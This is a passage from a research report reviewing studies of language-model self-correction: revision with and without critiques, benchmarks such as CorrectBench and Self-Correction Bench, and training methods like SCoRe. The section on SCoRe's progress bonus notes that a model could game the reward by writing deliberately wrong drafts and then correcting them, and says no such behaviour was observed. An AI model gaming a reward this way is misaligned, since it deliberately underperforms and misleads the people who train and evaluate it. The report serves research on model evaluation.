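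With the module, the complete system changes right answers to wrong ones more often than the original model does. The share of initially right answers that became wrong rose from about 6% to 10% for the larger model and from about 4% to 15% for the smaller one. Accuracy still improved because more than half of the first answers were wrong, and the share of those that were corrected rose much further, from 5% to 25% for the larger model and from under 1% to 31% for the smaller one.

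## Revising without an outside critique

In *ReCrit*, the model had to find its own errors. Revising without help from a person, a tool or another model is called self-correction. If it worked, nobody would have to write critiques. It sounds plausible, since people often reread their writing and notice mistakes they missed while writing it.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using only its own criticism, provided the drafts were as good as the model could make them on the first attempt.

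Revision worked when the model had reliable outside information, such as the results of running a program. It also worked after training on large sets of critiques, often more than 100,000, which the next section covers. Otherwise it worked only in unusual tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four given numbers, checking an answer takes one calculation.

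Outside information can make revision look more effective than it is. If a system searches the web only when it revises, the revision will probably be better than the draft, but the same search might have improved the draft just as much. Code is a fairer test, because a model can't run a program before writing it.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the critique is the weak point, and that models can revise well once they have a reliable critique. This seems to overstate how well models revise, because in *Feedback Friction* they left many accurate critiques unused.

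### Stopping at the right answer

Kamoi and colleagues also object that some well-known successes depended on the answer key. In RCI, a method from 2023, the researchers compared each answer with the key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. The model was never asked to revise a right answer, so the break rate was zero by design. This setup doesn't carry over to practical use, where someone who had the key wouldn't need the model.

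Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much difference this makes. They had models answer a question, review the answer and try again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the model stopped once its answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

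| Model and questions | Draft | After revision, with the key | After revision, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports that models gained accuracy by revising their answers when correct labels told them when to stop, but every gain turned into a loss without the labels. Even with the labels, GPT-3.5's 13.9-point gain on CommonSenseQA may not have required any self-correction. The questions have five options, so a model that replaced only its wrong answers, picking a new option at random in each round, would fix half of them in two rounds and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

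Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its accuracy on the same questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant, so asking the model to look for problems makes it more likely to choose one of them. The wording of the request also mattered a lot for weaker models. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% and never fell below 88.0% with any of three wordings, a loss of at most seven questions out of 200. For the best model of 2023, the result is therefore closer to no benefit than to serious harm.

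A poor first prompt can also make revision look useful. In a test of Self-Refine, another method from 2023, models wrote text that had to include every word on a list, and revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Kamoi and colleagues describe this kind of task as easy to check, but evidently that doesn't ensure that revision will improve a draft that is already good.

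Huang and colleagues also compared revision with voting. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers to GSM8K problems over two rounds, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. This process used nine answers per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers instead gave 88.2% accuracy.

### Finding the error and fixing it

If a model can't improve its own answer, it may be unable to find the mistake or unable to repair it. Tyen and colleagues tested these abilities separately. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first wrong step in each solution. The human annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. One puzzle was to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. The fourth step left out "hypochlorite", although the final answer had all four words in the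 right order.

Models did poorly on the same task. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%, when the researchers asked it about each step in turn. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact step with the first error, or correctly reported that there was none. GPT-4's accuracy also varied oddly between tasks. When it reasoned at length about each step, it scored 90.7% on puzzles about swapped objects but 10.3% on logical deduction. Asking about every step also produced more false alarms in correct solutions, as one would expect if each question carries some risk of a false alarm.

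To test whether PaLM 2 could repair an error, the researchers supplied the error's location. They kept the steps before it and had PaLM 2 regenerate the faulty step, allowing up to eight tries to get a different one. PaLM 2 then continued from the new step to the end. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
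|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

The true location was clearly better, but on four of the five puzzles a random location led to roughly half as many fixes or more. Some of the benefit therefore came from making another attempt. Even with the true location, most wrong answers stayed wrong.

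The researchers cut PaLM 2's solution off before the fourth step, which had left out a word, and sampled again. They gave the model no critique and didn't tell it that there was an error. People often cite this experiment as evidence that models can correct errors once someone points them out, but it shows only that the model could produce a better step, not that it could follow a comment.

A hint about an error's location also has to be right. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors without a hint and 15.5% when given its own guess at the location. A Claude model's rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. A wrong location probably draws attention away from the real mistake. Noticing errors didn't help much either. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and Claude only 10.1%, yet Claude fixed slightly more without a hint.

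A model that knows the right answer can still miss the error in a wrong solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked models to find the first wrong step in other people's solutions to math problems. GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time in school problems and 39.3% in harder ones. Giving it a correct solution for comparison raised these figures only to 63.6% and 43.7%. A model's ability to solve a problem hardly predicted whether it would find the error.

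One of their examples shows that a critic can fail even when it knows the answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, had to correct a solution while keeping the student's method. It left the original mistake in place and added false steps later so that the result matched the answer, even though it could do the disputed step correctly when it solved the problem from scratch. These models date from 2024, and current ones are surely better at finding errors, but skill at solving problems is still a poor guide to skill at criticising solutions.

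### The same error under another name

Some failures to self-correct may come from the blind spot described earlier. *Self-Correction Bench* measures it by placing the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there.

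The tests cover 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that models had really made. If $A_{\text{user}}$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error by the user, and $A_{\text{own}}$ the share after the same error in its own reply, the blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

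A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average reported earlier comes from 14 open models without reasoning training.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of errors in its own reply without the word and 90.2% with it, almost matching the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 90.8%. But every reply in these tests contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The experiments that stopped at the right answer had the same limitation.

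The study's 2026 version traces the blind spot to training data. In five common training datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Polished answers rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Reasoning models, whose training data does include such corrections, had little or no blind spot. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though almost none of the examples were about mathematics.

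The study also looks for the blind spot inside two small models, much as Phan and colleagues did for hidden self-correction. It takes the average difference in activations between an error in the model's reply and the same error in the user's message. This difference gives a direction that seems to represent whose turn the text belongs to. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies, while a random shift of the same size mostly did not. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

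When the error is in the user's message, the author changes and the model also begins a new reply, so the design cannot separate the effects of the two. A model asked to revise its own draft also begins a new reply. The blind spot is therefore better evidence about whether models catch errors in the middle of an answer than about how well they revise afterwards. In Ni's experiment, which did involve a new reply, changing the apparent author made little difference.

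The blind spot also matters much less for the errors models make naturally. When the researchers presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that the blind spot occurs when small disturbances grow as a model writes, which they express as a growth measure $\rho$ of at least 1. A word such as "Wait" then restores correction if its strength $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds

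$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

This doesn't seem to work. Whenever $\rho$ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. Yet in the experiments, "But" and "However" helped less than "Wait". The explanation from training data has much better support.

### CorrectBench

Most of these studies test one or two ways of prompting a model to correct itself. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 methods on their benchmark, CorrectBench, including some that use outside tools or extra training. They conclude that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on hard questions. The details of the study reduce the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues.

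The largest gains were on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. Each GPQA question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The first answers scored below that, which suggests that they had a flaw, perhaps in their format, that revision partly fixed.

On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but asking the model to reason step by step, with no revision, gave 92.0%. The gain from Self-Refine here again reflects a weak first prompt. Weak prompts don't fully explain Self-Refine's gains, because on MATH, a set of harder problems, it raised accuracy by 6.7 points while the step-by-step request lowered it by 2.5.

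Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer and then answers them. The last column below applies the accuracy formula from the section on testing to these rates.

| Questions | Accuracy of drafts | Fix rate | Break rate | Implied change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
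| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

The paper describes these rates as a success, since the model fixed a large share of its errors and broke few right answers. But on two of the three sets, Claude had so many right answers that breaking even a small share of them would cancel nearly all the gain from fixing errors. This calculation is approximate because the draft accuracies come from a different part of the study and may cover different questions.

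The conclusion that reasoning models gain little from self-correction has weaker support. It rests largely on DeepSeek-V3, which the paper counts as a reasoning model because it learned partly from R1's output, although R1 is the model DeepSeek built for reasoning. QwQ-32B, which is a reasoning model, improved considerably on most of the sets, but its starting scores were suspiciously low. It solved 19.9% of a set of simple coding tasks, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 73.4%.

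### Newer models and the older results

The blunt claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is no longer true. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on revising their answers with no outside help. One task was to assign true or false to each variable in a long logical formula so that the whole formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and every model improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

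They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The following fix and break rates are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Formulas: fix rate | Formulas: break rate | Exam: fix rate | Exam: break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
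| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for formulas, 2.5 for the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Accuracy also rose on the exam, by 1.2 to 7.0 points, yet four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers. A model that guessed again at random among five options would lose 80% of its right answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones, which is close to what Claude Haiku did. The four weaker models started at 16.5% or lower, so even guessing could have raised their scores. The formula results show real self-correction, but the exam results may mostly reflect models changing answers rather than correcting them. The study didn't compare the revisions with fresh second attempts, which would have helped distinguish the two.

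Kamoi and colleagues' point about easily checked tasks has therefore held up well. It has further support from Stav and colleagues, who split a broad reasoning benchmark into its separate tasks and had two models rate how easy each was to check. Revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models turned problems into logic programs. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, and stronger reasoning models made better use of it. A computer can run such programs, so some of that gain may come from outside information and not just from the models rechecking their own work.

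Self-correction can still do harm when the answer is hard to check. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, including several reasoning models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the yes-or-no questions, Zhang also tried five wordings of the request with 11 of the models. All five lowered average accuracy, and with the more forceful ones, the models changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Huang and colleagues found similar results in 2023.

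Some of the large gains in Zhang's results probably also arose because the model's first answers were far below what it could do. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama 3 8B on the same problems before any revision.

Very accurate models still have little to gain. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers on GSM8K (27%) but broke 31 of its 1,220 right ones (2.5%), so its accuracy fell slightly. About half of its first attempts had hit a limit on reasoning length, so the result could change with a higher limit. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that the errors of accurate models are also harder to fix. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than the weaker models did, although that rate is based on few errors.

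The difficulty of checking probably also helps explain why unguided revision achieved so little in *RefineBench*, which includes law essays and other open-ended answers.

This newer evidence also doesn't overturn the finding that voting beats revision when both use the same amount of computation. Neither Stav and colleagues nor Zhang compared revision with taking the most common of several independent answers generated with the same amount of computation.

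Since revision helps some answers and harms others, Zhang tried to predict whether revising an answer would be worthwhile, using signs in the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the predictor selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about cause and effect, using the predictor left accuracy unchanged when a gain of almost 28 points was possible. Zhang calls the results exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether the test questions were separate from those used to tune the predictor. The 86.0% may therefore be too high.

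## Training models to revise from critiques

Researchers can train the reviser instead of choosing which answers to revise. Training a model to find and correct its own errors has often taken very large sets of critiques. Much smaller sets have worked when the model receives its critiques from someone else, because it doesn't have to learn to find the errors.

### Learning from examples of revision

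The most direct method trains a model on triples, each made up of a faulty draft, a critique of it and a good revision. Using the symbols from the start of the report, the model sees the request $x$, the draft $y_0$ and the critique $c$, and training makes the revision $y_1$ more probable. For $N$ triples, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\bigl(y_1^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}, y_0^{(i)}, c^{(i)}\bigr),$$

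where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The log probability of a revision is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Training raises the probability of every token in the revision, whether it repeats the draft or makes the correction.

Chen and colleagues trained their reviser on triples for 44 short Python tasks. Each triple took people 27 minutes to write and cost $23 on average, or about $1,000 for the training set. On 128 other tasks that the original model had always failed, the trained reviser reached 19% pass@1 and 47% pass@10 with human critiques, up from 2.0% and 13.8% for the untrained model with one worked example in the prompt. The trained reviser wrote at least one correct program for 61% of the tasks.

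The model did not necessarily become better at using critiques. The researchers ran the test with shuffled critiques, described earlier, before this training and did not repeat it afterwards. They also didn't train a second reviser on the same drafts and revisions without the critiques. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice with this kind of task. Training the model on human-corrected programs, with no drafts or critiques, raised its pass@1 on a general set of tasks from 26% to 33%, which suggests how much such practice helps. With a gain of that size, the model would probably solve few of the tasks it had failed 30 times, so the critiques likely account for much of the improvement.

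The reviser's output also made good training data. Chen and colleagues took one correct revision for each of 78 tasks and trained the original model to write those programs from the request alone. Its pass@1 rose to 36%, compared with 22% after training on the tasks' reference solutions. They suggest that the revisions were easier to learn from because they resembled what the model already wrote. Training on revisions also scored three points higher than training on human-corrected programs, but the test had only 100 tasks, so that difference could be chance. The researchers count 122 critiques in the whole process, but this omits 50 of the 128 given to the reviser, which led to no correct revision. People had to write 172 in total.

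### Earlier revisers

Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (*Learning to Repair*, 2021) trained a reviser to correct plans for everyday goals. One plan for seeing an alligator allowed "drive to the zoo" and "get in the car" in either order. The critique was a general rule that you get in a car before driving. The reviser, a model with 11 billion parameters, had to identify the steps the rule applied to and write a short editing command, which a program then applied to the plan. This design limits over-editing because the model never rewrites the rest of the plan.

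The researchers trained the reviser on 843 triples. Its edits exactly matched the human ones in 38% of test cases, compared with 3.5% for a model trained on the same plans without critiques. With irrelevant critiques, the trained reviser matched only 3%. These results are strong evidence that the reviser used the critiques, and few other studies in this section include both controls. The exact-match score also undercounts the reviser's successes, because about half of the 50 non-matching edits the researchers inspected were rewordings of the human edit or acceptable alternatives.

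The evidence from conversation is weaker. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) used 1,376 human-written corrections to train a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite a chatbot's bad replies, given the conversation and the user's complaint. On the test set, the model scored 16.2 out of 100 for word overlap with human-written replies with the complaints, and 15.1 when trained without them. Adding training examples in which the chatbot's next reply was better raised the scores to 20.2 with complaints and 18.4 without.

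Word overlap is a poor measure here because most messages have many good replies. Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", also contain little to act on. When Shi and colleagues used the reviser to produce training data for the chatbot, they kept the roughly 62% of cases in which the complaint resembled the chatbot's next reply.

### Collecting the examples automatically

Human-written revisions are expensive. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, had models produce the examples instead. They divided the work between a generator, which writes a draft with probability $p_0(y_0 \mid x)$, and a separate corrector, which rewrites it. The probability of a final text $y$ is then

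$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0} p_0(y_0 \mid x)\, p_\theta\bigl(y \mid y_0, x, f(y_0)\bigr),$$

where $f(y_0)$ is the critique of the draft. The sum covers every possible draft, but in practice the generator writes one and the corrector revises it.

One task was to solve arithmetic word problems by writing short programs. The generator wrote many programs for each problem, and the researchers ran them to see which returned the right answer. A right program has value $v = 1$ and a wrong one has $v = 0$. The researchers paired each wrong program $y$ with right programs $y'$ for the same problem, and sampled the pairs with probability proportional to

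$$\exp\bigl(\alpha\,[v(y') - v(y)] + \beta\, s(y, y')\bigr).$$

Here $s$ measures how similar the two programs are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. Every pair in this task improves from 0 to 1, so only similarity affects the choice. If $\beta$ is 5, the procedure picks a correct program with a similarity of 0.9 about seven times as often as one with 0.5. The corrector learns to turn the wrong program into the correct one, and its revisions join the pool for the next round.

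In one problem, Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dogs, and the question is how many hours this takes in 30 days. The draft calculated 20 × 2 × 30, or 1,200, which is the number of minutes. The corrector added a line that divides by 60.

Weighting the choice of pairs toward similar programs made little difference. When the corrector revised only wrong drafts, 78.2% of the programs were right with the weighting and 77.3% without it. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when the second program in a pair no longer had to be better than the first.

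Most of these experiments used no critiques. In a further test, GPT-3 wrote a short critique after seeing the correct solution, for example that the program should subtract 3. If the program was already right, the critique was "Correct." The generator's drafts were right 49.0% of the time.

| | Corrector revises every program | Corrector revises only wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 74.3% | 79.8% |
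| With critiques | 81.8% | 82.4% |

The critiques added 7.5 points when the corrector revised every program, but only 2.6 when it revised only the incorrect ones. Much of their benefit therefore came from helping the corrector leave correct programs unchanged. GPT-3's critiques could also have revealed part of the solution, as Welleck and colleagues acknowledge.

For another task, writing a sentence that contains certain words, the critiques came from comparing each draft with its revision. If the revision added the word "read", the critique was to add "read". This easily ensures that each critique describes the change the model is supposed to learn. The share of required words that appeared in the final sentences rose only from 94.6% to 95.9%, but there was little room for improvement.

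Code review also produces triples without extra work, each consisting of the original code, a reviewer's comment and the changed code. The next section covers models that Meta fine-tuned for code review.

### Why a trained model may leave its draft alone

A model can be trained on thousands of successful corrections and still hardly revise its answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 mathematics problems. The model received no critique and was told only that its solution might contain an error. The table compares several kinds of training, including SCoRe, the researchers' own method. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

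| Training | Drafts right | Revisions right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
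| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After Kumar and colleagues trained a model only on successful corrections, it changed 35% of its right answers to wrong ones, up from 30% before training. The training data had no examples of when to keep an answer. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right fixed this, but the model then made fewer corrections or none. They also measured the edit distance between drafts and revisions and found that the trained models often changed nothing.

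A simple calculation suggests one way this can happen. Suppose that every training draft has ten lines, and that half the drafts need no change while the rest each need one line changed, at a place the model cannot predict. The first line then has a 5% chance of needing a change. If the first nine lines stay the same, the chance for the tenth rises to only 9%. Copying is therefore more likely than changing at every line, so a model that always picks the most likely continuation will return every draft unchanged, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. The tests did make the model pick the most likely continuation, though real revisions are less regular than in this example. A critique that identifies the faulty line would remove the problem by showing the model where to make the change.

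A second problem is that after training, a model makes different mistakes from the ones in its training examples. As Kumar and colleagues trained a model on pairs of wrong and right answers, it became steadily better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts but worse at correcting its own new ones. They found a similar result in coding. Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 47.3% of another model's faulty programs before training on pairs and 59.8% afterwards. But when the trained model wrote its own programs for a different set of tasks, revising them lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

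### Rewarding the correction

Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on its current drafts, but it doesn't automatically solve the first. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded right answers on the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the difference between them did not grow. The model could earn the reward either by learning to revise or by writing its best answer the first time and repeating it, and it mostly learned to do the latter.

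SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt and penalises the model if its first drafts drift away from those it wrote before training. The model can then score higher only by changing its answer on the second attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out the penalties for drifting from an earlier version of the model, is

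$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, an answer that goes from wrong to right scores 3, one that is right both times scores 2, one that stays wrong scores 0, and one that goes from right to wrong scores −1. ReCrit's rewards, described earlier, follow much the same pattern.

When $\alpha$ is above 1, this reward is higher for a wrong draft followed by a right revision than for two right answers, so a model could earn more by writing wrong drafts and then correcting them. There is no sign that this happened on the mathematics problems, where drafts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

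With SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of right drafts that revision made wrong fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong drafts it corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. At these rates, revision improves accuracy when fewer than about 86% of drafts are right, compared with about 24% before training.

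The coding results show more actual correction. After the model was trained on one set of Python tasks, revising its programs for another set raised its score from 52.4% to 64.6%. Revision raised the untrained model's score from 53.7% to 56.7%.

SCoRe also showed that revision can beat voting alone, which the studies in the previous section had not. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 drafts, revising each and then voting raised it by 10.5.

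Each part of the method seems to have helped. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. On 500 problems, each difference is about ten answers, so these estimates are rough. The researchers trained the model to revise once and did not test whether it would keep improving with more revisions.

### Training with a critic

More recent methods give the model critiques between attempts during training. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, one copy of the model acts as a student and another as a teacher, which sees the correct answer or the results of hidden tests. If the student's answer is wrong, the teacher writes a hint without revealing the solution, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer before the turns run out, and 0 otherwise. The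 teacher doesn't need to be a stronger model because it has information the student lacks.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics in this way and compared it with versions trained on single attempts or on worked solutions. All three did about equally well on the first attempt, but the lead of the version trained on conversations grew with each further hint. This is good evidence that training can improve later attempts by doing more than making the model better at mathematics. After similar training, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard applied mathematics problems with hints.

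In one example, Flash was given the same differential equation before and after training. The untrained model repeated its wrong answer after each of two specific hints, the second time without writing any reasoning. The trained model changed its approach after each hint and got the right answer on its third attempt. The researchers describe this as a difference in plasticity, or how readily a model changes its predictions when given new information.

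In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether training with critiques also improves a model's first draft. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from a much larger Qwen model. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, before any critique.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on two attempts with a critique | Also trained to write its revision first |
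|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

Song and colleagues conclude that plain training over two attempts improves the second attempt but yields little gain on the first. First attempts did improve, but on most tasks no more than after training without critiques. Binary Matrix is a large exception. In the Gemma experiment, training with hints also added nothing to the first attempt. When a critique reliably follows the first attempt, training puts less pressure on the model to get that attempt right.

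For the last column, the researchers also trained the model to produce its revised answer from the original request, much as imitation learning from language feedback does. The revisions evidently contained something useful that ordinary training over two attempts had not taught the model to include in its first draft.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used critiques only when a model failed all eight of its attempts at a mathematics problem. If at least one attempt was right, the model learned from the difference between right and wrong attempts in the usual way. If none was, there was no difference to learn from, so GPT-4o wrote a critique of the failures and the model tried again, for up to two more rounds. *MulFeRL* inserted the critique at the start of the model's reasoning instead of adding it to the request. Putting it in the request made the trained model less accurate when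 it later worked without critiques, by 3.3 points on one set of competition problems and 1.0 on MATH-500.

Li and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on university-level problems, giving it a new critique after each failed attempt. Accuracy rose with further critiques under every training method they compared, and was highest throughout with their own method. The gains shrank in later rounds, as they did for the untrained models in *Feedback Friction*. The model trained with their method had part of its lead before any critique, when it answered 55.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 49.9% for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

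### Data, new tasks and new critics

The methods differ in what they need and in how well their designs test the effect of the critique.

| Study | Training data | Who wrote the critiques | Test of the critique's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues | 843 triples | People | Training without critiques; irrelevant critiques |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,376 human corrections, plus better replies from the chatbot | People | Training without critiques |
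| Welleck and colleagues | The models' own outputs, with automatic scores | Templates or GPT-3 | Training without critiques |
| Chen and colleagues | 44 triples | People | Shuffled critiques, before training only |
| Kumar and colleagues | The model's own attempts | Nobody | None |
| *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* | The model's own attempts | A copy of the model that saw the answer | Training on single attempts |
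| Song and colleagues | The model's own attempts | A larger model | A notice saying only "correct" or "incorrect" |
| Li and colleagues | The model's own attempts at 4,000 problems | GPT-4o | None during revision |

Human-written triples are expensive, but they can teach a model to revise work that no program can check. Reinforcement learning needs no human revisions, and the critic can be another copy of the model, but it usually needs much more computation and problems with answers that a computer can check. Song and colleagues did apply their method to creative writing, using another model as the judge. For summaries and most ordinary requests, the accuracy of the reward would likewise depend on the judge.

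Some of what models learn from reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks. After Gemini 2.5 Flash trained with hints on mathematics alone, its accuracy with hints rose from 42% to 56% on language puzzles, but by only three to four points on visual puzzles and competitive programming. Training on single attempts changed accuracy on each of the three tasks by less than a point.

The same model also improved on eight of ten interactive tasks that involved no teacher. Its success rate at solving mazes, for instance, rose from 75.0% to 87.5%. But its score on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test and probably the closest of the ten to revising a draft, fell from 21.3% to 18.7%. General practice at responding to new information does not necessarily make a model better at editing.

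A corrector can also revise drafts from a different model than the one it was trained on. Welleck and colleagues trained a corrector with 1.3 billion parameters on drafts from a model of the same size, then used it on the far larger GPT-3. For a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 84.9% to 90.9%. Training the corrector on GPT-3's own drafts raised accuracy to 92.8%. The drafts were programs, and the corrector revised only the incorrect ones, so it could not break correct ones. The gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

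There is much less evidence on how trained revisers handle a new critic. The reinforcement learning studies with critiques mostly trained and tested models with the same kind of critic, which either had access to the answer or was far more capable than the student. Human comments are often shorter and less clear. In an example from *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, a user responds to a long explanation with "be concise". One leading model shortened the explanation, while another promised to be concise from then on but rewrote nothing. The researchers did not test whether their training helps with requests like this. The earlier ReflectionCoder result is a reason for caution, because training on one kind of critique made that model worse at using another.

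The quality of the training critic also matters. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several critics, then tested it without critiques on eight benchmarks. It averaged 68.4% after training with GPT-4o's critiques, 65.6% with critiques from an untrained copy of itself, and 61.3% with critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques reached 61.2%, so the weakest critic added almost nothing. Three competing methods scored lower with that critic than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

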